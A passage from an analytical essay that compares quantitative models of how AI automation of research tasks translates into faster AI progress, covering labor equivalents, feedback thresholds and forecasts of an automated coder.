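They get the return of 1 by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort, both of which they put at threefold a year. The figure for efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only the main phase of training. They also cite estimates for the whole process of building a model, which include the later phases. The figure for effort reflects growth of two- to threefold a year in staff and about threefold in chips. It leaves out the recent surge in computing power for AI workers, for which there are no public spending figures. Changing either figure moves the threshold:

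| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effort | Return | Gain in effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5× (whole process) | 3× | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10× (whole process) | 3× | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3× | 5× (if AI workers add a lot) | 0.7 | 23% |

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain per point by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. They assume AI gave engineers no uplift in early 2025 and a fourfold uplift in 2026, the figure Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well below 15 percent.

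They consider 9 percent generous because the staff probably overestimated their gains and labor is only one input to research effort. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, four times the labor means 2.1 times the effort, or 5 percent per point. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for Anthropic's uplift gives 3 percent. So if the tenfold estimate of efficiency growth is right, 9 percent passes the test, but the more realistic figures of 5 and 3 percent still fail.

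Their formula for converting capability into an equivalent number of copies provides another check. It implies that the gain in effort per point is their γ (0.15 to 0.3) multiplied by the share of research spending used to run AI workers. For a 15 percent gain per point, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on AI workers if γ is 0.3. If γ is 0.15, even the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough.

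However, the 9 percent gain per point is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain is rising. If the first ten points had brought uplift to 1.5 and the last six had brought it to 4, each of the last six would have raised labor by 18 percent and effort by about 9 percent. A company could therefore cross the threshold while its long-run average was still well below it.

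The feedback can still be important below 15 percent. At 9 percent per point, each 1 percent improvement in algorithms provides more than half of what the next one requires. By the same reasoning as in Davidson's calculator, this would more than double the pace of progress that a company's growing staff and chips could sustain on their own.

The speed of progress doesn't show whether a company has crossed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar condition, comparing how much each improvement raises future research productivity with how quickly progress gets harder. In its basic model, extra staff or chips make progress faster without changing which effect is stronger, so a company can progress very quickly even when its feedback would die out on its own. Just above the threshold, feedback may at first look like an ordinary speedup.

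Burtsev also includes the delay before an improvement helps to build the next system. If each improvement leads to another 1.5 times as large and the delay is six months, the extra progress can double at most about every ten months, however much research the company does. To go faster, the company has to shorten the delay. Forethought suggests that companies could do this by using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. For example, a 30-fold gain could allow a run that takes a third of the time and is still effectively ten times as large.

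Self-sustaining acceleration can also end. In Burtsev's model, progress gets harder as researchers approach the limits of their current methods, until the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. A major new method could restart the acceleration. Improvements that spread between companies could sustain an acceleration that no company could sustain alone. If each of two similar companies gets back 0.6 of every improvement from its own AI and another 0.5 from the other company's work, the total is 1.1, above the threshold.

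## Whether the two kinds of model can be compared through labor

The four conversions from task share to overall progress combine into one calculation. It gives the speedup implied by the engineer's claim that AI can do half of the imaginary company's research tasks and, run in reverse, the task share that the chief scientist's doubling of progress would require.

Suppose AI labor is unlimited, ρ is −2 across research tasks, and the parallelization exponent λ is 0.5. The other steps of the conversion use Greenblatt's constants, under which research effort grows with serial labor to the power of 0.55 and better algorithms supply two-thirds of AI progress. These settings come from different people, none of whom has published the combination, so the results are a new calculation rather than anyone's forecast.

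If AI can do half the tasks, the company's labor is worth 2.83 times its headcount. That many people would get as much done as the original staff working 1.68 times as fast. Research effort and algorithmic progress then rise by a factor of 1.33, and overall progress by a factor of 1.22. The last column repeats the calculation for tasks the company needs in fixed proportions.

| Tasks AI can do | Parallel labor equivalent | Serial labor equivalent | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress | Overall progress, fixed proportions |
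|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 32 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 32 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

The whole chain reduces to one line:

overall progress multiplier = 1/3 + 2/3 × (1 − f)^(−k), where k = 0.55 × λ × (ρ − 1)/ρ

With these settings, k is about 0.41, or 0.275 in fixed proportions. Each time AI cuts the share of work left to people tenfold, algorithmic progress becomes another 2.6 times as fast, or 1.9 times in fixed proportions.

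Starting from a speedup instead gives the labor and the task share behind it:

| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress | Serial labor equivalent | Parallel labor equivalent | Tasks AI can do, ρ = −2 | Tasks AI can do, fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 74% | 87% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 28 | 89% | 96% |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 155 | 97% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 7 | 34 | 1,180 | 99.1% | 99.9% |

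So the engineer and the scientist can't both be right under these settings. Automating half of the tasks gives a speedup of 1.2, and a speedup of 2 requires automating about 89 percent of them.

AI 2027 does poorly on the same test. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the superhuman coder a multiplier of 5 on algorithmic progress alone. In the chain, a multiplier of 5 requires a serial labor equivalent of about 19, or 350 times the headcount, and AI that can do 98 percent of all research tasks. A superhuman coder only has to automate coding, and if coding was half of the work, the chain gives a multiplier of 1.33. Most of the gap comes from computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland reached their 5 by estimating how much less compute the company would waste and how much smaller its experiments could be. Greenblatt's formula can count those savings only as extra labor. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore disagree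 with a task-share model mainly about how much plentiful code can increase the progress made with a fixed stock of chips.

### Which setting moves the answer most

The next table starts from the case where AI can do 90 percent of tasks and overall progress is 2.1 times as fast, and changes one setting at a time.

| Setting | Range | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can do | 50% to 99% | 1.2 to 4.8 |
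| ρ across tasks | fixed proportions to −0.5 | 1.6 to 4.8 |
| λ | 0.2 to 0.7 | 1.3 to 2.9 |
| Exponent on serial labor | 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.5 to 2.6 |
| AI workers per person | 1 to unlimited | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| Human time still needed per automated task | 10% of the original to none | 1.4 to 2.1 |
| Share of progress from algorithms | one-half to two-thirds | 1.8 to 2.1 |

The task share matters most, especially as it approaches 100 percent, but nobody has measured it. For a given task share, ρ matters most, but only when AI labor is abundant, because the speedup then has no ceiling at ρ = 0. With ten AI workers per person, every value of ρ up to 0 gives a speedup of about 1.6.

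ρ, λ and the exponent on labor affect the result only through their product, k, so errors in them compound. If all three are at the low ends of their ranges, AI that can do 90 percent of tasks speeds up overall progress by 1.1. If all three are at the high ends, the speedup is 20.

The labor equivalent is the least certain quantity in the backward direction. When these three settings are varied one at a time, doubling overall progress requires from 11 to more than 4,000 times the headcount, while the task share varies only from 67 to 99.6 percent. A company that knew its progress had doubled could conclude that AI was able to do most of its research tasks, but it would know very little about how many researchers its AI was worth.

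All of these figures describe the speed at the moment the AI arrives, before diminishing returns set in.

### What each model counts

The chain borrows its steps from models that were never built to fit together, and their speedups refer to different things.

| Model | Starting point | Where labor enters | What speedup it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Effective compute, which determines the share of tasks AI can do | People and AI workers do research tasks, alongside experiment compute | No single figure; software and hardware progress speed up over the simulation |
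| *GATE* | Effective compute, which determines the share of the whole economy's tasks | In the production of goods, but not in research | Economic growth; no multiplier for research |
| AI 2027 | A multiplier for each milestone | Only in the definitions of the milestones | Algorithmic progress, compared with people working alone |
| AI Futures Project | Trends in coding ability, coding uplift or revenue | In coding, after a discount for crowding; research taste is separate | Algorithmic progress at one moment, compared with no AI |
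| Kwa | Merged code per person | In one researcher's working time | One researcher's output, and from that the pace of research |

The AI Futures Project describes Davidson's model and GATE together, as models that split AI research into tasks and combine the automated share with compute. That fits Davidson's model, but the equation for software in *GATE* is:

growth rate of software efficiency = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

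S is software efficiency, I is the money spent on software research, θ is a constant, φ sets how quickly progress gets harder, and λ here applies to money, not to headcount. Researchers don't appear in the equation, so if an AI made every researcher ten times as productive and the research budget stayed the same, the equation would give the same progress. Automation speeds up software progress in GATE only by making the economy richer, so that it can spend more on research. Putting f = 0.5 from GATE into the chain therefore means calculating an effect that GATE leaves out.

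AI 2027 has the reverse problem, because its multipliers skip the steps between labor and progress. The AI Futures Project has estimated how this affected its forecasts. For one set of median estimates, the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one puts it in December 2031. About two of those five years are added because automation has a smaller effect before that milestone in the new model. The old model implicitly treated a doubling of research speed as a permanent doubling of the growth rate, as if ideas never got harder to find, and it used higher speedups for the AI systems that come before the superhuman coder. Another year comes from adding experiment compute, since labor was the only input to software progress in the old model. The rest comes from slower expected growth in staff and chips and from other revised estimates.

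A multiplier of 5 means different things in AI 2027 and the newer model. In AI 2027, all later progress would happen at five times the normal rate, whereas in the newer model the speedup fades unless research effort keeps growing faster than it used to.

### Is 2.83 a speed or a headcount?

Two models can share a formula but use it to measure different things. Kwa estimates that an eightfold increase in merged code makes a researcher at Anthropic 2.83 times as productive. He calls this serial uplift and uses it directly in Greenblatt's formula, which gives a research speedup of 1.77.

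The AI Futures Model also uses a CES function to combine the work of people and AI, but its developers treat the result as a headcount. A note in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 release describes the serial multiplier for coding labor as basically the square root of the parallel one. One of the developers says a coding uplift of 1.6 is like having 1.6 times as many software engineers, plus the staff to coordinate them. Under this rule, 2.83 would be a parallel labor equivalent, with a serial equivalent of 1.68.

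| Reading of 2.83 | Serial labor equivalent | Research effort | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| Headcount | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.22 |

Two researchers produce twice as much code and twice as much other work as one, and so does one researcher at double speed. Kwa's function gives an output of 2 in both cases, so it can't show which reading is right. Trammell explains why the two cases still differ in practice. Two research teams may do the same work twice, and the second copy of a discovery is mostly worthless, whereas a factory that doubles all its inputs can at least make the same goods twice.

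The choice between the two readings therefore depends on how the number was measured. Kwa starts from merged code per person. Time that researchers spend directing several AI agents or discarding the agents' duplicated work already lowers that figure, so discounting it again for crowding would count the same loss twice. This favors the serial reading. But merged code doesn't capture waiting. If the extra code lets a researcher run three experiments at once, but she still needs one result before she can design the next experiment, the AI's help is closer to having two extra colleagues than to working three times as fast. The best estimate of the overall speedup is probably between 1.22 and 1.51, and nearer 1.51 if researchers seldom wait for results.

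The AI Futures Model would not normally apply its square root to Kwa's 2.83, because the model counts only coding labor at that step. If every line of the eightfold code were useful, coding labor would be worth 8 times the headcount, and the square root of 8 is, coincidentally, also 2.83. Kwa's exponent is the share of their time that researchers spent coding, which was half, and the resulting 2.83 covers everything a researcher does. The exponent in the AI Futures Model is a penalty for crowding, and the resulting 2.83 covers only coding. With a ceiling of 20 on the gain from unlimited coding labor, the AI Futures formula turns this coding-only 2.83 into 1.44 times the research effort instead of 1.77.

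The word "doubling" is similarly ambiguous. Kwa calculates that Anthropic needs a researcher uplift of 3.52 to reach a twofold speedup, and he guesses that this could happen within about a year. Greenblatt's figure for a doubling is 5.3. Both use an exponent of 0.55, but Kwa counts only the speed of research, while Greenblatt also includes the third of AI progress that comes from bigger training runs. Kwa compares his figure with the threshold in Anthropic's safety assessments, which refers to the overall pace of the company's AI progress. If Greenblatt's split is right, an uplift of 3.52 would increase that overall pace by a factor of 1.67.

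Kwa also points out that a company can move much faster without getting any closer to such a threshold. If Anthropic's compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.52, it would do research 5.1 times as fast, but only a factor of 2 would count as a speedup from AI.

### Forecasts that start from uplift

The AI Futures Project used to forecast full automation of coding mainly from METR's measurements of the longest coding tasks that AI can complete. In December 2025 its developers considered these measurements the best benchmark available for this. They now see serious weaknesses in the method, including that it's unclear what task length would correspond to replacing a company's programmers. A commenter on the *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) replied that a solid trend in coding uplift is significantly better to extrapolate.

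In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began extrapolating uplift directly. Since an uplift of 1 means that AI provides no help, the quantity that grows exponentially in its simplest version is uplift minus 1. The forecast needs three numbers, for which Kokotajlo's median estimates are:

- a coding uplift of 2 today
- a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1
- an uplift of 20 at the automated coder, the point where a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI

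Raising uplift from 2 to 20 means raising uplift minus 1 from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes about 21 months and ends in the spring of 2028. The full model's median uplift at the automated coder is 32, and using 32 instead of 20 adds about four months.

There is little evidence for these inputs. Kokotajlo arrived at 2 by judgment, weighing METR's trial results of 1.04 to 1.2, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, against the 4 that Anthropic's staff reported and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for research labor as a whole. The doubling time comes from two surveys of Anthropic's staff. The uplift that staff reported rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to about three and a half months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, then to five, partly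 in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

He argues that the trend would still be right if staff always exaggerated by the same amount. But the first survey covered people chosen for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second covered a broader group. The calculation is also very sensitive to the first survey's small answer. If it had been 1.5 instead of 1.25, uplift minus 1 would have doubled 2.6 times instead of 3.6.

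A worse problem is that the model may mix two units, speed and headcount. The AI Futures Project defines coding uplift as a speedup for software engineers, but the model calculates it from total coding labor, which is the sum of human and AI labor. The threshold of 20 appears to be a headcount, since Kokotajlo derived it by lowering the model's 32. The surveys and METR's trial concern how much faster or more productive each person was. If today's uplift of 2 and its doubling time describe speed, the trend would reach the threshold in 9 months instead of 21, because 20 times the headcount gives a speedup of only 4.5 at λ = 0.5. The 21 months stand if Kokotajlo had already converted his 2 into a headcount, but the published explanation mentions no conversion.

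In the full model, the developers infer the task share from uplift. They choose an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of capability, and fit it to today's uplift and the rate at which uplift is growing. Then they find the capability level at which the curve reaches 100 percent. They set the curve's upper limit above 100 percent and cut it off at 100, because a curve that leveled off at exactly 100 would never reach it, and some coding tasks would always need people.

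The inferred task share depends heavily on ρ. One forecaster argued that an uplift of 1.6 at the start of 2026 implied 37.5 percent automation. He reasoned that if the share was at most 20 percent a year earlier, automation was spreading too fast for full automation to arrive very late. His 37.5 percent assumes fixed proportions. With ρ = −2, the AI Futures Model's default for coding tasks, the same uplift implies 27 percent. The share then rises less than half as fast, measured along an S-shaped curve, which makes his argument much weaker. The model's developers raised a more basic objection, that there is very little evidence about current uplift or the shape of the curve.

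The AI Futures Project also ran versions of its model that use the time-horizon trend or AI companies' revenue in place of uplift. These and the uplift version gave similar dates for the automated coder, which the model's developers find somewhat encouraging. The agreement is less impressive than it would be among three separate forecasts, because all three versions use the same model of how compute and algorithms grow, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple extrapolation before he chose his uplift estimates.

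The August update also corrected the baseline. The model had treated the current pace of progress as the pace without AI, an approximation that its developers now call increasingly false. Comparing a task-share model with a measured speedup requires the same correction. If AI already makes a company 1.2 times as fast as it would be without AI, a future pace twice the no-AI pace is 1.67 times today's pace.

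### When one number for labor exists

Better estimates of λ and ρ would narrow these differences, but they wouldn't guarantee that a labor equivalent exists. Research effort, R, depends on the number of people (L), the number of AI workers (A), experiment compute (C) and the level the algorithms have reached (S):

R = F(L, A, C, S)

A single labor equivalent, E, exists if L and A affect research only through E:

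R = G(E(L, A), C, S)

The two kinds of model can be compared through labor only if the number of people that one more AI worker can replace doesn't change with C or S. Economists call this condition weak separability. The number may change with L and A, as it does in the CES formula, where each extra AI worker replaces fewer people than the last. Greenblatt's formula satisfies the condition because it multiplies a power of labor by a term for compute.

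The AI Futures Model doesn't satisfy this condition for an AI that improves a company's research taste. In the version with a ceiling of 20, doubling the company's taste is worth as much as having 63 times as many coders. With ten times the experiment compute, it is worth only 34 times as many, because the extra coders have more chips to work with. If the ceiling is 2, no number of coders can match doubling taste. So the model needs two numbers to describe AI's contribution, one for coding and one for taste. This may be why the AI Futures Project objects to Forethought's practice of converting every gain into parallel workers, a unit it considers much less natural than taste.

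The earlier example of average and outstanding researchers fails the test even more clearly. 69 average researchers could match one outstanding researcher if they had enough chips to test all their ideas, but no number of them could if they had only enough to test ten ideas. If the average researchers are AI copies, their value in human terms depends on how much compute the company has.

The exchange rate can also depend on how good the algorithms already are. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent optimizing an algorithm to a robot picking apples. The robot picks everything up to a certain height, including some apples that people had missed, and can't reach the rest. According to *Does AI speed up research?*, which quotes their model, Cunningham and Shetty estimated that as of March 2026, agents could find improvements to leading algorithms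 worth about a week of a professional's labor. Running the agent again doesn't produce another week's worth of improvements.

On any one algorithm, the agent's first run is worth a week of labor and later runs are worth almost nothing, while another week of a person's work is still worth something. If someone invents a new kind of algorithm, the agent has easy improvements to find again. Its labor equivalent therefore depends on how recently people have given it something new to work on. Counting every run as a week of labor would greatly overstate what the agent contributes.

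The same thing happens in the earlier example, where training has two equally costly steps and AI can improve only one. Once AI has made its step ten times cheaper, another 1 percent improvement to that step saves less than a fifth as much as before. The value of a person's work falls much less, because a person can work on either step.

When the condition fails, the manager can still answer Greenblatt's questions correctly for her company with its present chips and algorithms, but her answer may be wrong for another company or for her own a year later. The size of the error depends on the unit. In the example of research taste, ten times the compute cuts the equivalent headcount from 63 to 34, but the equivalent speed only from 7.9 to 5.8. A serial labor equivalent is therefore safer to apply in a different setting.

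The final conversion, from algorithms to overall progress, relies on a similar assumption. Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency implies that a better algorithm helps equally at any scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme alternative in which capability is min(S, T) × T, where S is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If S and T start out equal, an AI that makes the algorithms ten times better adds nothing until the company has more compute. They mention this case because strong evidence shows that past algorithmic progress has favored large training runs.

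### Measuring the response directly

Cunningham and colleagues think the shape of the function for research isn't obvious. It depends on how much extra intelligence helps research and on how AI differs from people, and they consider both poorly understood. To judge whether progress can accelerate on its own, they need to know only the percentage by which algorithmic progress rises when AI becomes slightly more capable.

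A company could measure this without counting tasks or researchers by randomly giving some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then comparing how much each group improved its algorithms. If the new model scores two points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index and its teams make 10 percent more progress, the response is about 5 percent per point. That figure already includes the effects of coding, taste, waiting and the crowding of AI agents, so it needs no λ or ρ. The choice of index doesn't matter either. An index that gave twice as many points for the same improvement would halve the response per point and double the number of points gained from better algorithms, leaving their product unchanged.

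No company has published such an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues say there is almost no evidence on the response, because studies of uplift don't report how much more capable the AI had become. Their own rough estimate of 9 percent per point relies on the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported. That figure is a labor equivalent, so it is open to the same doubts about speed, headcount and survey answers. Their method needs fewer assumptions, but for now its data still come from labor equivalents.

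It also keeps part of the condition above, the assumption that research effort meets the same diminishing returns whatever it consists of. That assumption fails in the apple-picking case, where AI's improvements run out sooner than people's. A company could avoid this assumption by measuring how quickly returns diminish for its own AI, but that would take a series of experiments over time.

The bigger drawback of giving up the labor count is that a measurement taken at one level of automation doesn't hold far from that level. In the chain with ρ = −2, raising the automated share from 50 to 51 percent speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.8 percent, while raising it from 90 to 91 percent speeds it up by 4.4 percent. A company that measured the response at the first point and assumed it was constant would be wrong by a factor of five at the second. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response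 to keep rising and recommend measuring it continually. They also suggest modeling which tasks companies choose to automate as AI improves and how those choices change the response, which would bring task shares back into the calculation.

Without a labor count, nobody can check a claim about task shares against a claim about speed. An experiment might show that progress at the imaginary company rises by 5 percent per point, but it couldn't show whether that is consistent with the engineer's 50 percent, or what would happen if the company hired 500 more people or lost its best ten. We can at least use the chain to answer such questions, though the engineer's 50 percent could convert to a speedup of anywhere from 1.1 to 2, depending on settings that only experiments can determine.
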